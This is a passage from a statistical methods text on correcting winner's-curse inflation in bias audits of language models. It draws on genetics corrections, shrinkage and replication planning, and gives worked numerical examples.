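3. cut off 2.26% in each tail instead of 2.5%, to pay for the 0.5% risk that the interval from the first step is wrong.

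The hybrid interval can never be wider than the interval from the first step. If only penalties count and the runner-up is 1.29, the hybrid interval is −0.53 to 1.04 points, compared with −91 to 0.96 for the conditional interval. However, hybrid intervals lose the conditional guarantee. They are valid only on average over the possible winners, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a one-sided version that uses the first step's entire error allowance for lower limits. This would suit an auditor who only wants to state that a gap is at least a certain size.

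Hybrid intervals can be much narrower than conditional ones in real data. Andrews and colleagues used estimates of how neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes to select the best neighbourhoods in each of the 50 largest American commuting areas. The ordinary intervals for the advantage of the selected neighbourhoods averaged 1.13 percentile points in width, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46. The hybrid method reduced the estimated advantage from 12.25 percentile points to 10.27.

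Their other example shows that a disappointing replication need not be due to the winner's curse. JOBSTART, an American job-training programme from the 1980s, ran at 13 sites. The San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, ordinary 95% intervals for the best site contained the true effect only about 80% of the time, so selection looked like a plausible explanation for the disappointing result.

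On the actual data, however, the conditional and hybrid methods changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that chance had little influence on which site had the largest estimate. Even the corrected forecasts for the replication were entirely above zero, so the effect probably differed between the studies. The original report gave no standard errors for the individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues reconstructed them. The conclusion holds unless the real standard errors were about 1.7 times as large as the reconstructed ones. The simultaneous interval was 47% longer than the ordinary one and would have left the comparison with the most faithful replication sites unclear.

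*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found that hybrid intervals still widen as more candidates are added, because the first step has to cover all of them, including those with no chance of being picked.

### The zoom correction

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a simultaneous interval that adjusts little or not at all for candidates far behind the winner. Their zoom correction checks every possible set of true values against the estimates and keeps the compatible sets. This check allows a very wide margin for a candidate far below the top, which leaves almost all of the 5% error allowance for the close contenders. The interval for the winner contains every value the winner takes in the remaining sets.

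In the simple version, which allows any dependence between the errors, the distance r from the estimate down to the lower end solves

0.05 = sum over all j of S( max{ r, (D_j − r)/3 } )

Here D_j is the winner's lead over coefficient j, and S(x) is the probability that a random error exceeds x in either direction. The upper end uses D_j + r instead of D_j − r. If every lead is small, each term equals S(r), and the solution is the Bonferroni margin. If every lead is very large, only the winner's own term remains, and the solution is the ordinary margin of 1.96 standard errors.

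The correction does not narrow the interval for Model A, which remains 1.30 ± 1.51. The model's other coefficients all lie between −1.30 and 1.30, so no lead exceeds 2.60 points. The upper end would move down only if some lead exceeded twice the Bonferroni margin, or 3.02 points.

Suppose instead that one coefficient was 5 points and the other 19 were zero. The zoom interval would be 3.49 to 5.99. It would extend above the estimate by the ordinary margin and below it by the full Bonferroni margin. If the largest coefficient were 7 points, the interval would be 6.02 to 7.98, the same as the ordinary interval. The lower end, which matters most for a claim of bias, tightens only when the largest coefficient leads the others by more than four Bonferroni margins, about 6 points. This is very cautious, because the inflation from selection almost disappears when one true effect is 2 points and the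 others are zero.

The zoom correction needs few assumptions. Conditional and hybrid intervals require roughly normal estimates and a good estimate of how their errors are correlated, but the zoom correction can do without both. The same interval also covers both the selected effect and the largest true effect. Zrnic and Fithian used it to find which models could truly be the best, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. By win rate, ordinary simultaneous inference left nine candidates and the zoom correction left six. By a score that accounts for the strength of the opponents, ordinary simultaneous inference left two and the zoom correction left one.

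Another of their examples resembles a bias audit. They regressed the perceived politeness of online requests on 21 features of the wording and took the largest coefficient, which was for indirectness. This coefficient stood out so clearly that the zoom and conditional intervals were almost identical to the ordinary one. The hybrid interval was slightly wider because it always reserves part of its error allowance for the first step.

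### Adding randomness to the choice

The conditional method of Bakshi and colleagues avoids very wide intervals by choosing the winner partly at random. It selects coefficient j with probability proportional to exp(b_j / (τ·s)), where s is the spread of the estimates and τ controls the amount of randomness. Larger estimates are more likely to win, but a tiny difference doesn't decide the winner, so a narrow lead no longer makes the interval very wide. The analyst chooses an acceptable average loss in selection quality, which determines τ.

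In their simulations with normal data and three winners, the standard conditional intervals were 5.5 times as long as theirs when the contenders were close and twice as long when the contenders were well separated. Their intervals were also no longer than those from the zoom correction, even though their guarantee is stronger.

This works well for choosing treatments to study further, but it is awkward for a public audit. Two auditors with identical data could name different groups, and one who disliked the result could repeat the random draw. Fixing the random seed before the audit would prevent repeated draws, but two auditors could still name different groups.

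### Splitting the data or collecting more

An auditor can avoid all these calculations by choosing the coefficient on one half of the data and estimating it on the other. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the coefficient, an ordinary interval is valid, conditionally and unconditionally, whatever the selection rule was. In the invented audit, using half the ratings would raise the standard error from 0.5 to 0.71 points and give a margin of 1.39, a little narrower than the simultaneous margin of 1.51.

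The greater drawback is that choosing on half the data leads to worse choices. If one coefficient has a true gap of 1.5 points and the other 19 are zero, the real gap comes out largest in 78% of audits that use all the data, but in only 49% of those that use half. In the JOBSTART simulations by Andrews and colleagues, choosing the site on half the data lowered the average true effect of the chosen site by $514, or about 26%.

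Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the two estimates. It gave the least biased estimates for similar treatments in *Valuing Winners*. In an audit, however, the halves may select different coefficients, as two runs of the same audit often do. The average then doesn't estimate either effect.

These drawbacks come from having a fixed amount of data, as clinical trials normally do. An auditor of a language model can usually generate more. The auditor of Model A could use all the existing ratings to choose the coefficient, then collect 320 new ratings for that attribute in that task. The new estimate would have a standard error of 0.5 and an ordinary margin of 0.98 points, and it would need no correction for selection. The original audit used 320 ratings in each of four tasks, so this would increase the total by a quarter. About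 4,900 new ratings would narrow the margin to 0.25 points.

This two-stage plan also fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that selection and estimation call for different allocations of data. Choosing the right winner requires enough data on every contender, while measuring its effect requires more data on the winner. Their design for experiments compromises between the two by minimising

(gap between the treatments)² × probability of choosing the wrong one + variance of the final estimate

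The first term gives more weight to a correct choice when a mistake would have serious consequences. An auditor with a limited budget could similarly run a broad first stage, then spend the rest of the budget on the coefficient selected there.

The new ratings should come from new profiles, names and wordings. Otherwise the second stage would repeat, and seem to confirm, any peculiarity of the first, such as the effect of a single name in the pain study by Young and Matthews. The second stage also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn by then.

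The auditor should decide before the second stage to publish the new estimate, whatever it is. If the auditor retests five coefficients and reports only the largest new estimate, the selection problem returns, with five candidates instead of 20. Reporting all five with simultaneous intervals would avoid this but widen the margin from 0.98 to 1.28 points. For most audits of models that are still available, collecting a few hundred new ratings would be easier to justify than using a complicated correction.

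## Corrections for the winner's curse from genome-wide association studies

Geneticists have dealt with the same selection effect for more than twenty years, on a much larger scale. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches human DNA for variants, positions where people commonly differ, that are associated with a trait such as height or a disease such as diabetes. A typical study tests about a million variants, each with its own regression. To keep false positives rare, geneticists usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million and corresponds to a z-value of about 5.45. The first reported effects often shrank when researchers measured them again in a new sample.

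Because new DNA samples are expensive, geneticists also developed ways to correct the original estimates. Several of these corrections need only the coefficients and their standard errors, so a reader could apply them to a published bias audit.

### How far genetic effects shrank

Jiang, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse*, measured the inflation using UK Biobank, a large British health database. They randomly split the data into three equal parts 100 times, each time using one part as the original study. Some variants had estimated effects on body mass index up to five times as large in the splits where they reached significance as their average across all splits. For variants whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or lower, the inflation was under 25%. All the parts came from one population, so differences between studies can't explain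 these results.

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, collected 332 papers on measurable traits that included an attempt to replicate the findings in a second sample. Only 100 passed their checks, mainly because many of the others reported too little data. These 100 papers contained 1,652 independent findings. If the original estimates had been right, about 1,498 findings should have reached p < 0.05 in the second sample, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the expected number to 888.

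The remaining gap seems to come from two flaws in the papers. Some looked for an effect in people of one ancestry and tried to replicate it in people of another. Many reported only the maximum size of the replication sample, although data on individual variants were often missing for some people. This made their replications look more powerful than they were. In the 39 papers with neither flaw, the corrected estimates predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. Bias audits can also overstate their sample size, because some models often fail to return a usable rating. An auditor should therefore report the number of usable ratings behind each coefficient.

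### Conditional likelihood

Palmer and Pe'er used a correction from Zhong and Prentice (2008), in *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies*. Ghosh, Zou and Wright (2008), in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans*, developed a closely related one. Both start from the likelihood of a true effect θ, which is how probable the observed z-value would be if θ were true. Since readers see only estimates that passed the threshold c, the calculation divides by the probability of passing:

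L(θ) = φ(z − θ) / [Q(c − θ) + Q(c + θ)]

Here φ and Q are the height of the normal curve and the area to its right, as before. Small true effects rarely pass the threshold, so dividing by a small probability makes them more plausible than they would otherwise be. The value of θ with the highest likelihood solves

z = θ + [φ(c − θ) − φ(c + θ)] / [Q(c − θ) + Q(c + θ)]

The right-hand side is the average z-value among significant results when the true effect is θ. The method therefore picks the true effect for which the observed estimate would be a typical significant result.

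For Model A, z is 2.6 and c is 1.96. At θ = 1.47, the fraction is 0.3527/0.3124 = 1.13, and 1.47 + 1.13 = 2.60, which equals z. The corrected estimate is therefore 1.47 standard errors, or 0.74 points instead of 1.30.

Ghosh and colleagues also proposed replacing the peak of the likelihood curve with its mean, which gives 0.91 points for Model A, or with the average of the peak and the mean, which gives 0.82. The peak does better when the true effect is close to zero, and the mean when it is larger. Zhong and Prentice also offer weighted averages of the corrected and uncorrected estimates.

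No formula of this kind can remove the bias completely. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies*, proved this for a one-sided test. Suppose that subtracting some amount g(z) from every significant z-value removed the bias whatever the true effect. Then g would have to satisfy

∫ g(z)·φ(z − θ) dz = φ(c − θ) for every θ, integrating from c upwards

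Only a spike at exactly z = c does this. It would leave every estimate above the threshold unchanged, and those are the inflated ones.

In practice, conditional likelihood corrects small effects too little and large ones too much. The table shows this for a single coefficient in the invented audit, taking the peak of the conditional likelihood as the corrected estimate.

| True effect (points) | Average significant estimate | Average after correction |
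|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| 2.0 | 2.03 | 1.92 |

When the true effect is 1.5 points, the corrected estimate is on average too low by about as much as the uncorrected estimate is too high.

The corrected estimates are also noisy. Lowering Model A's coefficient from 1.30 points to 1.225 would lower its corrected value from 0.74 to 0.50, a drop about three times as large. Xu, Craiu and Sun cite an example from earlier work in which a replication needed 1,261 people, but the corrected estimates implied sample sizes from about 500 to about 100,000.

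For an audit score, the more basic limitation is that conditional likelihood corrects for the significance filter but not for taking the maximum. Model A's corrected value would be 0.74 whether the auditor had tested one coefficient or a thousand. For an unbiased model with 20 coefficients, nonzero scores would still average about 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 before correction. The correction does reduce the jump at the threshold, because a coefficient that barely passes now scores 0.24 points instead of 0.98.

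### Bootstrap bias reduction

Resampling can correct for both selection steps, because the analyst can repeat the selection in every resample. Sun and Bull introduced the idea to genetics in 2005 for the strongest signal in a genome-wide scan, and Faye and colleagues extended it to many signals at once in 2011. In a bias audit, it would work as follows:

1. draw cases at random with replacement until the resample is as large as the original data, which leaves out about 37% of the cases;
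2. estimate all 20 coefficients in the resample and pick the largest significant one;
3. estimate the same coefficient from the cases left out;
4. repeat this at least 100 times, average the difference between the two estimates, and subtract it from the original score.

The coefficient picked in step 2 can differ each time. According to *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis*, this corrects for the ranking. A simpler version that resamples one variant at a time corrects only for the threshold.

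The difference in step 4 is slightly too large. A resample that contains many cases with a large gap leaves few of them out, so the two estimates tend to err in opposite directions. Faye and colleagues adjust for this. *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation* compares three versions of the bootstrap and recommends a plain subtraction like the one above when power is low, and a weighted version otherwise.

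Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, proposed a version that doesn't need the individual data. It adds a random normal error to each z-value, finds the new winner, and subtracts that winner's original value from its new one to estimate the inflation. With a million variants, one round is enough because a smooth curve through the results averages out the noise. An auditor with 20 coefficients would have to repeat the process many times.

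Comparing the winner in each resample with its own original value avoids much of the ordinary bootstrap's problem with a maximum. In the earlier example of an unbiased model, the largest estimate averaged 2.17 standard errors and the largest resampled one 3.07. Resampling adds errors as large as the original ones, so on average half of the resampled winner's size, 1.53 standard errors, comes from the added error. Subtracting 1.53 from 2.17 leaves 0.64 standard errors, or 0.32 points. The ordinary bootstrap would leave twice as much. If one coefficient is far larger than the others, it wins every resample and the method correctly subtracts almost nothing.

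### The inverse quantile method

Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse*, derived a correction from multiple-testing adjustment. Adjusting for many tests raises p-values towards 1, and a p-value of 1 corresponds to a z-value of 0. They therefore adjust the p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and convert them back into z-values:

corrected z = sign(z) · Φ⁻¹(1 − p\*/2)

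Here p\* is the adjusted p-value, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. Model A's largest coefficient has a p-value of 0.0093. If none of the other coefficients is nearly as large, the adjusted p-value is 20 × 0.0093 = 0.186. The corrected z-value is the point with half of that, 0.093, of the area under the curve to its right. This point is 1.32, so Model A's estimate falls to 0.66 points.

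The analogy between p-values and effect sizes works well for an unbiased model, though it is loose because an adjusted p-value isn't designed to estimate anything. If the errors are independent, the adjusted p-value of the largest coefficient is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like the p-value of a single test. The corrected estimate then averages 0.80 standard errors (0.40 points), as it would if the auditor had tested only one coefficient.

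The method shrinks an estimate too much when one real effect stands out among many zeros. For example, an estimate of 2.00 points with a p-value of 0.00006 has an adjusted p-value of 0.0013 and a corrected estimate of 1.61. Conditional likelihood would give 1.97, which is closer to the truth in such a case. Bigdeli and colleagues describe their method as conservative, and it provides no standard errors.

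Bigdeli and colleagues tested their correction on two schizophrenia studies. The later study had about four times as many participants as the earlier one, so its z-values should have been about twice as large. They corrected the earlier z-values, doubled them, and predicted that 46 regions of DNA would reach significance, compared with the 11 found in the earlier study. Of these 46 regions, 34 overlapped with the later study's findings. This is a good result, but 18 of the 34 lie in a single stretch of chromosome 6 where neighbouring variants are strongly correlated. The prediction was also easier because the later study built on the earlier data.

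### Which corrections reduce the error

A correction can lower the average bias and still make individual estimates worse by adding noise. Forde and colleagues therefore compared methods by mean squared error, which includes both bias and noise. They split UK Biobank data into two random halves of about 166,000 people each, corrected the significant estimates from one half, and compared them with the estimates from the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the comparison. The table gives the error after correction divided by the error without it, so values above 1 mean that the correction increased the error.

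| Data | Conditional likelihood (peak) | Conditional likelihood (average of peak and mean) | Bootstrap | Inverse quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index, first half | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Body mass index, second half | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Height, first half | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Height, second half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Conditional likelihood more than tripled the error in one case. It also often increased the error in simulations, where the bootstrap reduced the root mean squared error by an average of 15% over eight settings. Empirical Bayes methods, which use all the estimates to infer how large true effects tend to be, performed about as well as the bootstrap and the inverse quantile method.

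These results can be consistent with those of Palmer and Pe'er, whose conditional-likelihood correction predicted the number of replications across 707 findings almost perfectly. Such a total can be right even when many of the individual corrections are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A bias score is a single corrected number, so its error has no others to cancel it. Geneticists still use conditional likelihood, for example in *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes*, and it has the advantage of working on one published coefficient at a time.

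The bootstrap and the inverse quantile method also failed in the type 2 diabetes data set. One half of the data had 31 significant variants, representing only about two independent signals. Most of their effects were larger in the other half, so every correction moved the estimates in the wrong direction, and the inverse quantile method nearly quadrupled the error. With two signals, this could easily be due to chance. Forde and colleagues recommend having at least 30 independent significant signals before relying on the bootstrap, the inverse quantile method or empirical Bayes.

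### From a million variants to twenty coefficients

An audit with 20 coefficients can't supply 30 independent signals. The corrections may still reduce the average error over many audits, but they won't necessarily improve any particular one. A leaderboard that covers many models could reach 30 by pooling their coefficients, if the models respond to demographics in broadly similar ways.

Correction is more necessary in a bias audit because the significance threshold is looser. At 10% power, significant estimates average 1.4 times the true effect with the genetic threshold and 3.7 times with a threshold of 0.05. The results of Forde and colleagues also support this. When they relaxed the threshold from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, every method improved on the uncorrected estimates in all six data sets, and the bootstrap, the inverse quantile method and empirical Bayes cut the mean squared error by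 65 to 70% on average. A threshold of 0.05 is looser still, so conditional likelihood may not perform as poorly in an audit as it did at the strict genetic threshold.

In genetics, most variants have no detectable effect on a given trait, but in Chupilkin's audit more than half of the 90 credit coefficients were significant. Conditional likelihood does not use this information, but the inverse quantile method does. If ten of Model A's 20 coefficients were 1.16 points or more, it would reduce the largest only to about 1.03 points, instead of 0.66. The smaller correction is sensible if the ten coefficients are separate evidence that the model responds to demographics.

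The inverse quantile method is not sensible when the groups overlap. If Model A's largest coefficient concerned all Black applicants and its second-largest, 1.29 points, concerned Black women, the method would give 0.83 points instead of 0.66, although both coefficients come largely from the same ratings. Neighbouring variants cause the same problem in genetics. Palmer and Pe'er kept one variant at random from each stretch of DNA, because choosing the strongest would have added another selection step. An auditor could decide in advance which of several overlapping groups to keep. The bootstrap that resamples cases does not require this step, since the overlap is present in every resample.

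For most audits, the bootstrap on the original ratings is the best of these corrections. A reader who has only the published coefficients can use the inverse quantile method as a rough check. A reader who has only the largest coefficient and its standard error can still use conditional likelihood, but the result is probably still too high when the auditor tested many coefficients.

### Replication as the standard

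Geneticists rarely treat a corrected estimate as final. They usually pick variants in a discovery study, then measure them in new people in a replication study. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, argue that in most applications an effect size is useful only once the association has been replicated.

Corrected estimates are still useful for planning the replication. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the auditor would need about 370 new ratings if Model A's true gap were 1.30 points, about 1,150 if it were 0.74, and about 1,440 if it were 0.66. An exact repeat with 320 ratings would reach significance 74% of the time if the gap were 1.30 points, but only 31% if it were 0.74. Without the correction, an auditor could easily mistake a nonsignificant result from an underpowered replication for evidence that the gap never existed.

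Many genetic studies average the discovery and replication estimates, which brings back part of the inflation. If the same number of new ratings gave 0.60 points for Model A, the average would be 0.95, which is still inflated by the selected estimate of 1.30. Bowden and Dudbridge derived a combined estimate that removes this bias and is more precise than the replication estimate alone. Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2016), in *Accounting for selection and correlation*, extended it to correlated estimates, which would suit audits with overlapping groups. These methods matter most when new data are scarce. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, call large-scale replication of Meta's online experiments prohibitively expensive. An auditor of a language model, however, usually needs only more queries to replicate a result and can report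 the new estimate by itself.

A replication can also reveal problems that no correction for selection would fix. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, found that the winner's curse often can't fully explain why genetic findings fail to replicate, because the studies differ. Such differences may also help explain why Lukk's 0.09-point effect was about half as large when Vohra and Ravikiran measured it in hiring. The original estimate is almost four standard errors from zero, so conditional likelihood would lower it only to 0.088. An auditor should therefore repeat the original task first, then vary it to see how far the result extends.

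The auditor should also define a successful replication before collecting the new ratings. Palmer and Pe'er found that the genetics papers defined replication in several ways, and a lenient definition can make almost any result look confirmed. For Model A, a reasonable definition would require the coefficient for the same attribute and task to have the same sign and a p-value below 0.05 in the new data alone. Palmer and Pe'er also found that papers in the most prestigious journals replicated more findings than their statistical power should have allowed, which suggests that journals favoured successful replications. Bias audits will have the same problem if auditors publish only successful replications.

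## Estimating all demographic effects together

Most of the genetic corrections adjust one coefficient at a time. A hierarchical (or multilevel) model estimates all the demographic effects in an audit together. If most of the 20 coefficients are no larger than chance would produce, the largest is probably mostly noise too, but it is easier to believe if many of them are large.

### A common distribution of true effects

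The hierarchical model assumes that the true effects β₁, …, β_k vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ (tau), and that each estimated coefficient b_j is its true effect plus random error:

β_j ~ N(0, τ²)

b_j = β_j + e_j, with e_j ~ N(0, SE²)

Here N(0, τ²) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Suppose for now that the auditor knows τ and estimates β_j by multiplying b_j by a factor w between 0 and 1. The average squared error is then

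(1 − w)²·τ² + w²·SE²

The first term is the cost of shrinking the true effect and the second is the noise that remains. The sum is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Multiplying a coefficient by the shrinkage factor gives the best estimate of the true effect. This estimate is half the coefficient if the true effects vary as much as the noise does, and close to zero if they vary much less.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate τ from the coefficients. Noise adds to their spread, so a squared coefficient averages τ² + SE². Subtracting the noise gives the moment estimate:

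estimated τ² = mean squared coefficient − mean squared SE

If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero.

Suppose the squared z-values average 1.15 for Model A and 1.05 for Model B. With no bias, they would average 1. Since every standard error is 0.5 points, A's mean squared coefficient is 1.15 × 0.25 = 0.2875. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.25 leaves 0.0375, and its square root, 0.19 points, is the estimate of τ. The shrinkage factor is 0.0375/0.2875 = 0.13, which reduces A's largest coefficient from 1.30 to 0.17 points.

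| Model | Mean squared z | Estimated τ (points) | 95% interval for τ | Largest coefficient | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0 to 0.59 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Neither spread is distinguishable from zero. An unbiased model's 20 squared z-values would add up to at least A's total of 23 in 29% of audits, and to at least B's total of 21 in 40%. There is also no evidence that the two models differ (p = 0.84).

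The shrunken estimate of 0.17 is uncertain because it depends on τ. If τ were 0.59, the top of A's interval, the coefficient would shrink only to 0.76. The James–Stein rule of 1961, as Efron presents it, instead multiplies each estimate by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared z-values. For Model A, this factor is 1 − 18/23 = 0.22, which shrinks the coefficient to 0.28 points. A fully Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible values of τ rather than relying on one.

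### The spread as a bias score

The spread τ can serve as a bias score. It is the typical size of a model's true effects (strictly, their root mean square), in the same units as the coefficients. Because it uses no significance threshold, it doesn't jump when one coefficient becomes significant. If one of A's coefficients moved from 1.95 to 1.97 standard errors, the estimate of τ would rise only from 0.194 to 0.196 points.

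An unbiased model still gets an estimate of τ above zero in 46% of audits, because the average of its squared z-values exceeds its expected value almost half the time. But these false scores are small. Including the zeros, the estimate averages 0.11 points, compared with 0.78 for the largest-significant score.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proposed the same kind of correction for a related problem, measuring how much a classifier's accuracy varies between groups. They showed that noise inflates several common summaries, including the variance between groups, the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation from the average. They corrected the variance by subtracting the mean squared standard error, a formula that goes back to Cochran (1954). The corrected variance measures variation around the average of the groups instead of around zero, so it doesn't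 depend on a reference group. This makes it the better version for an attribute with many categories, such as caste.

The bootstrap adds a second round of noise, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice the squared standard error from each resampled variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, with a classifier that was equally accurate for every group. None of 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero when they subtracted the noise once, compared with 99.7% when they subtracted it twice.

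The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared the share of high earners it correctly identified across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and age. The corrected intervals included zero, partly because some groups were tiny, with the oldest age group making up 0.1% of the test data.

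The same uncertainty makes the estimate of τ imprecise in a small audit. If A's true spread were 0.19 points, the auditor would have only about an even chance of distinguishing it from zero, even with four times as many ratings. Correlated errors also make the estimate less precise. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate of τ² would still be right on average, but its random error for an unbiased model would be 2.4 times as large.

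A more serious limitation is that τ is an average. A single gap of 2 points among 20 coefficients gives the same τ as gaps of 0.45 points in all 20. Adding 20 attributes that the model ignores would lower τ from 0.45 to 0.32 without helping the affected group. An auditor can therefore use τ to compare models only if they are tested on the same attributes and tasks, and a low τ doesn't rule out a severe penalty for one group.

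### Average gaps and shares of significant tests

Two simpler scores also summarise all the coefficients, but both depend on the amount of data. One is the mean absolute gap, which is the average size of the coefficients, ignoring sign. The other is the share of tests that reach significance, which resembles the sensitivity score of Kearney and colleagues. The table shows both scores for an unbiased model and a biased one whose true effects have a spread of 0.5 points. The true mean absolute gap is 0 for the unbiased model and 0.40 for the biased one.

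| Number of ratings | Mean absolute gap, unbiased | Mean absolute gap, biased | Share significant, unbiased | Share significant, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit | 0.40 | 0.56 | 5% | 17% |
| 4 times as many | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5% | 38% |
| 16 times as many | 0.10 | 0.41 | 5% | 63% |

More data lowers the mean absolute gap and raises the share of significant tests in the biased model. An unbiased model in the original audit would have almost the same mean absolute gap (0.40) as the biased model in an audit 16 times as large (0.41). The estimate of τ² would average 0.25 for the biased model at every sample size, before any negative estimates are set to zero.

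Shrinking the coefficients before averaging their absolute values doesn't solve this. Van Zwet and Cator show that, under the hierarchical model, the average absolute coefficient is too large by a factor of √(SE² + τ²)/τ, and the average absolute shrunken coefficient is too small by the same factor. If A's τ were 0.19, that factor would be 2.8.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* ranks eleven models by their mean absolute gap. The models read transcripts of emergency calls and assigned each a priority from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). Each of 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one cue: a sign that someone was Muslim, a person's gender, or a description of the suspect as a Black man. The researchers ran each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin. Each model's score averages 30 absolute gaps between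 versions, one for each scenario in each language. The scores ranged from 0.269 priority levels for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick, an 8.1-fold difference.

Noise can't explain DeepSeek's score. To produce an average gap of 0.269 by chance, its answers would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 levels in every scenario, but in the six scenarios about violence in progress, all the models almost always chose the same level. Llama's score could be pure noise, because an unbiased model whose answer was one level off about once in 35 calls would score roughly the same. The models differ, but the 8.1-fold ratio is uncertain because noise could account for much of Llama's score, the denominator.

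The choice of scenarios also affects the scores. The average gap was 0.015 levels in the six violent scenarios and 0.207 in the other nine, which covered situations that left more room for judgement, such as an abandoned bag or a person loitering. An audit with a larger share of violent scenarios would have made every model look fairer.

One scenario can also dominate a model's average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 0.221. When a caller reported a man loitering near a monument, a sign that the man was Muslim lowered the priority Claude assigned by 1.67 levels in English and 2.00 in Mandarin. These two gaps account for 55% of the total behind Claude's score, and its average would be 0.11 without them. The dispatch audit warns that a single bias score per model would hide such differences.

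*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from Cohere, scores bias as the share of tests that find a significant difference. Each model summarised how well a résumé suited a job. The evaluators changed the applicant's race or gender and tested whether properties of the summary changed, such as its reading ease, subjectivity and regard for the applicant. Command A failed none of the gender tests and about 1% of the race tests. Command R7B, a smaller Cohere model, failed about 4% of the race tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none.

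The evaluation usefully generated the summaries five times to show how much the score varied, and it reported results with both Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. But the score doesn't measure how much the summaries changed, and a larger set of résumés would have made the same differences significant more often. The failure rates also depend on how many tests each correction covers. For example, if a Bonferroni correction covers only three properties of the same summaries, an unbiased model can fail up to 1.7% of tests, so a rate of 1% could occur without bias.

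The share is also unstable when there are few tests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) examined the decisions of simulated people played by five language models and found significant demographic differences in 2 to 10 of 12 test cases, depending on the model. The gap between 2 and 10 is large, but the gap between Llama 3.1, with 8, and Mixtral 8x7B, with 6, could easily be due to chance.

### Empirical Bayes and Tweedie's formula

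In Bayesian statistics, the assumed distribution of true effects is called the prior. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the same data, as the moment estimate of τ does. That estimate assumes a normal prior, which Tweedie's formula doesn't require. Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examined it as a correction for inflation in the largest estimates.

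Let p(z) be the density of the observed z-values, a smooth version of their histogram. In the form Forde and colleagues give, the expected true effect behind a z-value, in standard errors, is

E(θ | z) = z + slope of log p(z) at z

To the right of the histogram's peak, the density has a negative slope, so the formula lowers the estimate, and a steeper slope lowers it more. An observed 2.6 is more likely to be a smaller true effect plus a positive error if many more effects lie around 2 than around 3.

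If the z-values are normal with mean zero and variance V, the slope at z is −z/V and the formula becomes z·(1 − 1/V). For Model A, V is 1.15 and z is 2.6, which gives 0.34 standard errors, or 0.17 points. This matches the earlier result because the normal hierarchical model is a special case of Tweedie's formula.

The slope is hard to estimate. A GWAS has a million z-values, but a histogram of 20 is far too rough, especially at the edge, where the largest coefficient lies. An auditor could pool coefficients from many models, such as the 90 in each setting of Chupilkin's audit. Pooling assumes that the models' biases follow a similar distribution, so it would make a very biased model look less biased if the others were fair.

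When the prior is right, shrinkage alone removes the winner's curse. Suppose that τ and the standard error are both 0.5 points. Significant coefficients would then average about 1.3 points in size, while the true effects behind them would average 0.65 in the same direction. Multiplying the coefficients by the shrinkage factor, 0.5, makes the two averages equal. Van Zwet and Cator conclude that shrinkage is necessary to reduce the bias from focusing on interesting results, although statisticians usually describe shrinkage as accepting some bias in return for less noise.

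### Whether pooling replaces multiple-testing correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that hierarchical models largely remove the need for multiple-testing correction. They think true effects in social science are almost never exactly zero, so researchers should worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's sign or size wrong. A Bonferroni correction widens each interval without moving its centre, whereas a hierarchical model moves the estimates towards each other (partial pooling). This multiplies the z-value of a single effect by the square root of the shrinkage factor, which lowers Model A's z-value from 2.6 to 0.94.

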